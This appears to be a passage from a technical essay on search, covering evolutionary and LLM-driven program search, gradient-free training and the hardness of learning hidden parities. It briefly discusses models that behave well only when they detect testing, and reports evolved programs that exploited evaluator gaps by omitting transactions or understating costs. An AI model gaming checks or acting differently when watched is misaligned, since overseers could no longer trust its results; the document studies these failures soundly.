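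Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request as an ordinary user might, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be useless for another.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. This is meant to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The distribution would include the inputs on which such a model behaves differently, but each would be extremely rare. If the inputs were uniformly random sequences of 20 tokens, one particular trigger would have a probability of about 1 in 2^312, while Wu and Hilton's experiments went no lower than 1 in 2^30. The behaviour would also have to be defined very strictly, because a harmless model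 might otherwise show it by accident on some of the many strange inputs.

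## What does evolutionary search add?

Evolutionary search builds on its best unsuccessful candidates by repeating two steps. *Variation* makes altered copies of them, and *selection* keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

### Dawkins's weasel program

The best-known illustration is in the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. He imagined a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar, and asked how long it would take to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. There are 27^28, or about 10^40, strings of this length, so the line has 133 bits of rarity under random typing. A computer that had typed ten million random strings a second since the universe began would have had about 4 chances in 10^16 of typing the line.

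Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional random errors. It compares each copy with the target line, then repeats the process with the closest match. In one run it reached the line in 43 generations.

A simpler version of the program shows why keeping partial matches reduces the number of tries. Suppose the program replaces one randomly chosen character with a random symbol, and keeps the change unless it lowers the number of correct characters. When k characters are wrong, a change corrects one with probability (k/28) × (1/27), so the next improvement takes 756/k tries on average. A random string usually has about one correct character, so we add up the waits from k = 27 down to k = 1, which gives about 2,900 tries. Blind typing takes far more because it must get all 28 characters right in the same try, so the probabilities for each character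 multiply.

If the score had been all or nothing, 2,900 tries would have gained at most 11.5 bits. The graded score supplies the rest of the 133 bits, because it shows after every try whether the last change helped.

Critics correctly object that Dawkins's program must already contain the target line to count matching characters, so it could print the line without searching. Dawkins said much the same himself. He called the model misleading because natural selection has no distant goal and favours only what helps an organism to survive or reproduce now. He meant the program only to answer the argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved, which treats them as the result of a single random draw. The program shows how much that calculation changes when small improvements accumulate. Dawkins later pointed to programs that evolved spider webs and scored each web by the flies it caught,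 so nobody had to specify a web in advance.

A useful search score must therefore reward progress without containing the answer. In the running example, the share of tokens without the letter e does this because it favours no particular sentence.

### Running times with and without partial credit

Mathematicians have worked out how long the simplest evolutionary algorithm takes on a string of n bits. The algorithm has four steps:

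1. It starts with a random string.
2. It copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so that one bit flips on average.
3. It keeps the copy if it scores at least as high as the original, and otherwise keeps the original.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the score is the number of correct bits. When k bits are wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least k/(e × n). The next improvement takes at most (e × n)/k tries on average. Adding these waits for every k from 1 to n gives about e × n × ln(n) tries. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Benjamin Doerr, 2021) cites proofs of upper and lower bounds that both have this leading term.

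On the needle function, the same algorithm takes about 2^n/(1 − 1/e) tries on average, or 1.58 × 2^n. Until it finds the needle, every copy scores 0, as its original did, so the algorithm accepts every change and moves at random. It is slower than blind sampling, which averages 2^n tries, because about 37% of the copies have no flipped bits and only repeat the previous test. Skipping those copies would remove this disadvantage, but by the bound given earlier, no method can average fewer than (2^n + 1)/2 tries.

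| Bits in the string | Tries with partial credit | Tries on the needle function |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 1.7 million |
| 50 | 530 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 2 × 10^30 |

The middle column uses only the leading term. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (Doerr, Doerr and Yang, 2018) notes a further correction proportional to n, which lowers the figures somewhat because a random string already has about half its bits right. For 100 bits, adding up the waits from 50 wrong bits down to one gives at most about 1,220 tries.

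Even with partial credit, evolutionary search is slower than the bit-by-bit search described earlier. Flipping exactly one random bit per copy takes about 450 tries for 100 bits. Doerr and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it only mutates one earlier string at a time and treats all positions and bit values alike. The best such method takes about 435 tries. Bit-by-bit search needs at most 101, but the searcher has to know that each bit contributes to the score separately. Evolutionary search can be used without knowing how the score works.

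### Local optima and misleading scores

A *local optimum* is a candidate that every small change makes worse, although better candidates exist further away. In the running example, suppose the score also penalises bad grammar. To get from "They are" to "I am", a search that changes one word at a time would have to pass through "I are" or "They am", but it rejects both because they score worse.

A standard test function has such a gap just before the target. Its score rises with each correct bit until k bits are still wrong, then drops until the whole string is right. The algorithm quickly reaches the edge of the gap, but must then flip all k remaining bits in a single copy. For a string of n bits, the chance of this is about 1/(e × n^k). With 100 bits, it takes about 27,000 tries when k = 2, 2.7 million when k = 3, and 27 billion when k = 5. A program that flips exactly one bit per copy never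 crosses the gap.

Doerr and colleagues report that the best mutation rate for crossing a gap of k bits is about k flips per copy, rather than one. With k = 3 and 100 bits, this cuts the number of tries needed from 2.7 million to about 700,000. But the higher rate also flips more of the bits that are already correct, so when the score is simply the number of correct bits, the search takes about two and a half times as long.

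Partial credit can also make evolutionary search slower than blind sampling. On a *trap function*, the score rises with every wrong bit, except that the completely correct string scores highest. The algorithm moves to the string with every bit wrong, and from there all n bits must flip at once, which has probability 1/n^n. For 100 bits that takes about 10^200 tries, compared with 10^30 for blind sampling. As Doerr explains, n^n is also the worst this algorithm can do on any function, because every copy has at least a 1/n^n chance of being the target. A searcher who distrusts a score can alternate evolutionary steps with blind draws, which takes at most twice as many tries as the faster of the two alone.

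### A wider target

Accepting near misses as hits makes the target larger, but doesn't by itself guide evolution towards it. In *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, Doerr and Kelley (2024) count any n-bit string with at most k wrong bits as a hit and score every other string zero. They analyse *random local search*, which flips one random bit at each step. If k is small compared with n, the search takes about 2^n/C(n, k) steps, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

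Their exact formula gives the following averages for 100 bits, beside those for blind sampling:

| Wrong bits allowed | Blind sampling | Random local search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 1.28 × 10^30 |
| 1 | 1.26 × 10^28 | 1.31 × 10^28 |
| 10 | 6.5 × 10^16 | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| 25 | 3.5 million | 10.9 million |

Allowing ten wrong bits reduces the number of draws blind sampling needs by a factor of about 2 × 10^13, and the number of steps local search needs by slightly less. Local search is slower because each candidate differs from the last by only one bit, so one miss usually follows another. When k is close to n/2, about half of all strings are hits, so blind sampling needs only a couple of draws, but the number of steps local search needs still grows in proportion to n.

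### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes to the text of a computer program nearly always break it. A language model can read the program and propose an edit that leaves it working and might improve it. Suppose a good solution needs five improvements, and each draw from the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next one. A search that keeps each improvement takes about 5,000 draws. If a single draw had to contain all five, and their chances multiplied, the search would take about 10^15 draws. Multilevel splitting, described earlier, uses the same arithmetic to estimate a probability.

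Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied evolutionary search to mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator and reported surpassing the best known results on important problems in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023). FunSearch divided its programs into separate groups, or islands, to keep them varied, and showed the model several earlier programs so that it could combine them.

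AlphaEvolve, which the same company introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a wider range of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that a language model mutates and an evaluator scores. One cycle works as follows:

1. The user provides a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
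3. A language model writes modified versions.
4. The system runs these and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best working programs join the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system can use islands or MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Both methods help avoid local optima, since a program that scores poorly now may have a better descendant than the current leader.

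Engineers and mathematicians have used AlphaEvolve widely. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists uses in data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results include a set of 593 points in 11 dimensions for the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

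People still do much of the work of making a problem searchable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They needed a score that rises as the search approaches an unknown answer, whereas the weasel program scores phrases against a known target.

### How much of the machinery is necessary?

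These systems have many parts, and their designers rarely compared them with simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One baseline draws programs independently and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

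| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent draws | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |

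Independent draws matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. AlphaEvolve's figures are not directly comparable, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is weak for any single problem, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one evolutionary run on each.

Changing how the problem was stated made more difference than changing the search method. For one inequality, all the methods, including AlphaEvolve, improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without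 it.

The open-source results suggest that no particular design is essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmarks, using open-weight models and a different island system.

*Hill sampling* removes nearly all the components of evolutionary search, including islands and the archive. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) ask a language model for 64 or 512 independent edits of the best program so far. If the best new program scores at least as high, it becomes the starting point for the next round. This is close to the simple algorithm for bit strings above, with a language model making the changes and many copies per round, although they present it as an alternative to evolution.

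| Problem | Hill sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result | Programs drawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.6359830849 | 2.6358627564 | 2.6359830774 | 7,168 | 4.5 hours |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | 35,840 | 12 hours |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 | 1,024 | 1.2 hours |

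The times are for eight Nvidia H100 chips. The circle-packing record improves on the previous one by about three parts in a billion, so it mainly shows that a very simple method can match the best results of the complicated ones. Beck and colleagues also mention a very slightly better unpublished result from another group.

On circle packing, only versions of hill sampling reached the top score, and independent edits of the original program fell short. Hill sampling also found the best single solution on the overlap problem. Beck and colleagues then added archives, islands, random or deliberately different programs, and feedback from running the code, but none of these significantly improved the results, and most made them worse. Evolving the model's weights didn't help either.

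On the sets problem, every method stopped at the same score, about 4% below AlphaEvolve's. This is partly because the starting program searched for sets of whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. Small edits to a program that searches in the wrong place may never move it to the right one, leaving the search at a local optimum. In a separate run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about sparse sets, hill sampling reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

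Evolutionary search makes most of its progress early. In *Relay, Don't Route*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve 60 times for 100 generations, with a cheap and a strong model on three tasks. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79% with the strong one. A typical run had only seven breakthroughs. The bit-string model also slows down as it approaches its target, because fewer changes are improvements. But a ShinkaEvolve run's rank at generation 20 was a poor guide to its final rank, with a correlation of only 0.32.

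### Six hundred runs and the price of a proposal

Evolutionary systems usually report their budget in *proposals*, or candidate programs. But an independent draw takes less compute than an evolutionary proposal, because its prompt needs only the task description. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, and it grows during the run.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in the logs of 600 runs. They used three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with 40 runs for each pair and 200 proposals per run. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini wrote all the programs. Three of the tasks came from computer systems:

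- PRISM, which schedules requests to language models
- Cloudcast, which plans cheap ways to send data to many places
- transaction scheduling, which orders database transactions so that they finish sooner

The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

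| Source of a program | Average tokens per program |
|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 |
| EvoX | 27,000 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,900 |
| Independent draw | 4,100 to 6,000, depending on the task |

On individual tasks, a proposal used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. On one task, one evolutionary system used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of proposals. On average, a proposal took 5.7 times as much computation as an independent draw, so the usual comparison, with equal numbers of proposals and draws, gives independent sampling about a sixth as much computation.

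Oved and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 independent programs per task and compared the best scores at equal cost. They also removed programs that had exploited the evaluator. The table divides the best evolutionary score by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.05 means that evolution did 5% better. The ranges cover the three systems.

| Task | Equal number of proposals | Equal number of tokens |
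|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was at most 5% on 12 of the 15 pairs, and independent sampling was slightly ahead on one of these. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues explain that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, sampling a new program worked almost as well.

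They conclude that the advantage of evolutionary systems often comes from the accounting. Their figures support a weaker claim, because giving independent sampling about six times as many draws reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Even before the extra draws, the advantage was small on most tasks once the cheating programs were removed.

The comparison also stops early, because it could not go beyond the number of tokens that the 8,000 independent draws had used. That was 28 to 48 million tokens per task, or about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. At that point, doubling the number of independent draws was adding between 0% and 3.6% to the best score, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds.

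The margin also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's margin was 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30% across the three systems tasks and was 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where there had been almost no difference with gpt-5-mini. All three models are small and inexpensive, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

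A ratio of scores can also understate what evolution adds to a search for a rare output. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary systems beat independent sampling by 4%. Their best packings were close to the record, which suggests that none of the thousands of independent programs came within about 3% of it. The last doubling of the number of independent draws did not improve the best score. If the target is a packing close to the record, a 4% gap in score may therefore correspond to many bits.

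### Longer runs or more of them

A search with a fixed number of proposals can use them in one long run or several shorter ones. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used the same three systems and five tasks to compare ways of dividing the proposals. On PRISM, with about 800 proposals in total, EvoX did best with four runs of 196, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped improving after about 40 proposals per run, so it was better to start a new run than to extend an existing one.

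The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. Many papers in this field report one to three runs, so some of their rankings may depend on luck or on the chosen budget.

### When selection finds a fault in the checker

In the transaction scheduling task, each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score was one million divided by one plus the total time taken. AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. It scored 21,277, while EvoX's highest-scoring program scored 4,386.

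The evaluator accepted this because it checked the transactions in the returned list for errors and repeats, but didn't check whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap, though it left out only about 45 of the 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times.

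Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the three-transaction program. If each run has a 5% chance of finding such a fault, there is a 14% chance of seeing it at least once in three runs and an 87% chance in 40. More search therefore makes it more likely that the highest score is false, as with the imperfect checkers discussed earlier.

False successes then spread, because the search copies whatever scores highest. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates reached the score that trick earned.

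Two more of the five evaluators had serious gaps. On PRISM, a program could score well while answering only 2% of requests, and without an extra check such programs would have won 22 of 120 runs. Cloudcast calculated the price of a plan from network data that the program submitted, so a program could understate its costs. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn checked the finished output directly, and Oved and colleagues found no false successes there. Beck and colleagues also saw programs exploit their evaluators, and added stricter checks before their main experiments.

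Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completed. That would have exposed the incomplete schedules immediately, but not the Cloudcast programs that delivered all the data and misreported the price. Rerunning those programs gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the original network data revealed the error.

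## What does a gradient add, and when does it carry no information?

Evolutionary search has to try a change to find out whether it helps. When it varies the parameters of a neural network, each trial changes all the parameters together and gives one score. A *gradient* gives the slope of the score for each parameter separately. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient is (3, −2). Raising the first by 0.01 then adds about 0.03 to the score, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.02. A small step along the gradient raises the score more than any other step of the same length.

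*Backpropagation* computes the gradient by working backwards from the score through the network's calculations, applying the chain rule at each stage. This takes about three times as much computation as computing the score alone, however many parameters there are. Measuring the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take a billion and one evaluations of the score for a network with a billion parameters. But backpropagation requires access to the network's internal calculations and a score that changes smoothly with the parameters.

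### The price of using scores alone

A searcher who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by moving all d parameters at once in a random direction z. If f is the score, θ the current parameters and u a small number, the estimate is

[f(θ + uz) − f(θ)] / u × z

The fraction is the slope in direction z, and multiplying it by z turns it into a vector. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) explain in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that for small u the average of these estimates is almost exactly the true gradient.

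A single estimate of the gradient is nearly all noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the estimate's expected squared length is d times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, the estimate is typically about 1,000 times too long, and almost all of the excess points in irrelevant directions. In general, the searcher has to take steps about d times smaller to stop this irrelevant movement from cancelling the gain.

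Duchi and colleagues worked out how many more steps a search needs when it uses pairs of scores instead of gradients on *convex* problems, which are bowl-shaped and have no false optima. For a problem with d variables, the guaranteed error after k steps is proportional to √(d/k) with pairs of scores and to √(1/k) with gradients, so pairs of scores need about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They also prove that no method using pairs of noisy scores can do much better in the worst case.

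A factor of d adds a lot of computation, but far less than finding a good direction by luck would. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 60 degrees of the gradient is about one in 10^64, or 213 bits of rarity. Score-only methods don't need such luck, because about half of all very small random steps raise the score and many small gains add up.

### Why large models escape most of this cost

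Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train a model with billions of parameters from scores, which would be impossible if the slowdown from dimension applied in full. MeZO estimates each step from two evaluations, one on either side of the current parameters. It regenerates the random direction from a stored seed, so it needs no more memory than running the model, while backpropagation needed up to 12 times as much.

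On a model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary training, or beat it, on 7 of 11 language tasks. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary training, so the number of steps grew by a factor of 32, far less than the number of parameters.

Their explanation depends on how the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, curves around the current parameters. Moving in an irrelevant direction does harm only if the loss curves upwards in that direction. The *effective rank* is the total curvature divided by the largest curvature in any one direction. If a million-parameter model has equal curvature in 100 directions and none in the rest, its effective rank is 100. Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown for such a model depends on its effective rank rather than its number of parameters.

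They could not check the assumption directly, because measuring the effective rank of a large model takes too much computation. Earlier evidence is consistent with it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting every parameter. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a report of a model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

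Evolution strategies are a more extreme example. They score many random perturbations of a model's weights and move the weights towards the better ones. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 perturbations per step. They calculate that the model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moved along the gradient.

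For most of the run, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the unperturbed one, yet the model kept improving. In a space this large, random perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. A weighted average of N perturbations keeps the expected movement along the gradient and shrinks the irrelevant part by a factor of √N. Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to a normal step, also improved the model, but more slowly.

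Smaller perturbations more often raised the model's score, but the model learned less from them. On a fine scale the score jumps irregularly, which hides the slope. Dailey and colleagues therefore describe a best perturbation size, large enough for the slope's effect to stand out from the jumps but small enough that curvature doesn't dominate.

All of these results start from a pretrained model. MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble the model's pretraining text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch with evolution strategies requires large populations, so we probably shouldn't assume that the effective dimension is low without pretraining.

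### When an example of the target is available

Training on one example of the wanted output can make that output likely without first sampling it by chance. The program computes the log probability that the model assigns to the example, then follows the gradient to increase it.

The logarithm is essential because the gradient of p is far too small to use for an output with a probability of one in 10^94. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so it points in the same direction but has an ordinary size.

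If a softmax function gives the right token a probability q, the slope of log q with respect to that token's score is 1 − q. The push towards the right token therefore gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, approaching a maximum of 1. The slope with respect to any other token's score is minus that token's probability.

The simplest model is a table with one adjustable score for each of 50,000 tokens at each of 20 positions. All the scores start equal, so a particular sequence starts with 312 bits of rarity. At each step, the program adds the gradient of the sequence's log-probability to the scores.

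| Steps | Probability of the right token at each position | Rarity of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 312 bits |
| 5 | 0.3% | 168 bits |
| 10 | 26% | 39 bits |
| 20 | 89% | 3.3 bits |

After 20 steps, the model writes the sequence about once in ten draws. Unguided sampling would need around 10^94 draws to find it once. In a real model the positions share their parameters, so the numbers would differ, but backpropagation uses the same slopes to compute the gradient for the weights.

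The 312 bits came from the example, just as the weasel program's bits came from its stored line. A searcher who can write one sentence without the letter e can therefore make a model repeat it, but teaching the model to avoid the letter in general takes many varied examples. If nobody can supply an example, the search has to rely on the checker.

### Scores with no slope

A checker that accepts or rejects a finished text has no gradient with respect to the text, because tokens are discrete. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, the gradient with respect to its weights carries no information either. A slight change to the weights usually leaves every token the same, so the checker's result stays the same too. The gradient is therefore zero except where the result jumps, and there it is undefined.

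Drawing the tokens at random makes the average score equal to the probability p of hitting the target, which changes smoothly as the token probabilities change. But the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so it is tiny when the target is rare, and estimating it from sampled rewards requires some draws that hit the target.

Score-only methods can still use a score with jumps if their perturbations are large enough to cross some of them. Malladi and colleagues trained a model with 350 million parameters on its accuracy, counting each answer as right or wrong. On a task of sorting questions by topic, this raised accuracy from 32.0% to 68.6%, while training on the log-probability of the right answers reached 94.3%. On a simpler task, classifying sentiment as positive or negative, training on accuracy did almost as well as training on log-probability, reaching 92.7% compared with 93.3%.

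Accuracy over many questions gives partial credit, since a small improvement in the model can correct a few answers. On a needle function, the perturbed models almost always all score zero, so the estimated gradient is zero.

### Hidden parities

A smooth score can be just as uninformative. The standard example is the *parity function*, which gives +1 if an input contains an even number of ones and −1 if odd. In the hidden version, only some positions count, and the learner has to work out which. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a row of switches, some of which control a single light bulb. Flipping a connected switch always changes the light, and the other switches do nothing.

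Suppose the hidden positions are the first and third of four. The input 1011 has two ones in those positions, so its label is +1. A guess of the first, third and fourth positions is nearly right, but it predicts the wrong label whenever the fourth bit is 1, which is half the time. Every wrong guess predicts the correct label for exactly half of all possible inputs, so a nearly correct set of positions is no more accurate than any other wrong set.

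A neural network doesn't have to guess a set outright. Its output varies smoothly with its weights, so its loss has a gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much this gradient depends on which parity is hidden. For d bits there are 2^d possible parities. They prove that, for a parity chosen at random, the expected squared distance between its gradient and the average gradient over all parities is at most

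G² / 2^d

where G² is a limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

The bound is easiest to derive for squared error. For any one weight, let g(x) be how fast the network's output on input x changes with that weight. The hidden parity h affects the gradient only through its correlation with g, which is the average of h(x) × g(x) over all inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero and they behave like perpendicular axes. The squares of g's correlations with all 2^d parities therefore add up to the average of g², just as the squared coordinates of an arrow add up to its squared length. The average squared correlation is that total divided by 2^d, and adding this up over all the weights gives the bound.

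With 60 bits, there are about 1.15 × 10^18 parities. The gradient for the hidden parity typically differs from the average gradient by at most G/2^30, which is less than a billionth of G. Fewer than one parity in a million shifts the gradient from the average by more than a millionth of G. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone can hide the difference.

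In practice, the program also estimates the gradient from a limited number of examples. With m examples, the estimate is typically wrong by about G/√m. Detecting a difference of G/2^30 would therefore take around 2^60 examples, as many as there are parities to try.

The bound applies to every network design, so a larger network doesn't avoid it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent any parity exactly. Learning became harder as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

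The argument relies on the parity being unknown, since a designer who knows the positions can build them into the network. However, Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a standard method can fail to learn even one fixed parity. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained from random weights with a little noise added to each gradient step. Unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponentially large in the number of relevant bits, s, the network's correlation with the parity almost certainly stays below e^(−s/18). This limit is strong for several hundred relevant bits but weak for 60, where it is about 0.04.

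Training on intermediate answers as well as the final one can restore the missing signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks to predict the parity of the slopes in groups of images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. When the networks learned from the final answer alone, training slowed as the groups grew, until it made no visible progress. When the networks were also trained on each line's slope, they did far better after 2,500 training steps than they had after 20,000 steps on the final answer alone.

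### Sparse parities and hidden progress

The problem is easier if only a few bits matter. If three of the 60 bits are relevant, there are 34,220 possible sets, so the target has 15 bits of rarity instead of 60. The same variance bound then allows a typical difference of up to G/185, which a program could detect with tens of thousands of examples.

Computer scientists describe this kind of limit with *statistical queries*. Each query gives the learner the average of some quantity over all examples, with a small error, and the learner never uses individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind. If k of the n bits are relevant, such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries when the error is of constant size, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Yet about k × log(n) examples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits.

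Edelman and colleagues express the limit as a trade-off between four resources. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, τ the error in each gradient and δ a probability. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible sets)

then for at least one parity, all T steps are independent of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. There are about 7.5 × 10^10 ways to choose 10 bits out of 60. A network with 1,000 parameters, trained for 1,000 steps with τ = 0.1, would therefore have at least a 99% chance of learning nothing at all about some parity of this kind. A larger network, longer training or more precise gradients could each overcome the limit.

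Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in such results. The results apply to the worst parity for a given method, and they usually let an adversary choose the errors. Ordinary training has random errors, so the limits don't automatically apply to it.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, where k was two, three or four and n was 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, problem size and other settings in their main experiments, there was at least one learning rate at which at least 20% of runs solved the problem within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical limit for statistical queries.

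Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of training and then rose suddenly. The timing doesn't fit a blind search, although one would also produce a sudden rise. A search that tries sets at random is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples it was trained on.

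Their analysis shows that the network makes steady progress before its accuracy improves. At the start, the gradient is slightly different for weights attached to the relevant bits. Repeated steps amplify this difference, but the network's answers remain close to guesses until those weights are large enough. For a simplified network, they prove that the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned nothing, and measuring the weights may show progress much earlier.

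The gradient still saves little work compared with trying every set of k bits. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require specifying in advance that only a few bits matter.

### Hard even without bad local optima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that local optima, which can trap evolutionary search, can't fully explain these training failures. The paper studies *tree tensor networks*, which combine their inputs in stages along the branches of a tree. These models can represent every parity, so the statistical-query limit applies to them too.

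Furman and colleagues prove that if such a model can represent the target exactly, any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, provided its parameters are the smallest that give the same outputs. Even without that condition, there is a path from any imperfect solution to a better one along which the loss never rises.

They suggest that very flat *saddle points* cause the difficulty instead. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions. For the parity of all n bits, they found a half-learned state from which a small move of length s can lower the loss by at most a constant times s^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so a move of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10^−33 times that constant. The gradient is therefore almost useless for finding a direction that lowers the loss. Their proof covers one such point, so it doesn't establish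 that these points usually slow training.

### A fast solution by another method

Hidden parities are easy to find with *Gaussian elimination*, the school method of solving simultaneous equations by adding and subtracting them. Each position has an unknown that is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in these unknowns, where all that matters is whether a total is odd or even.

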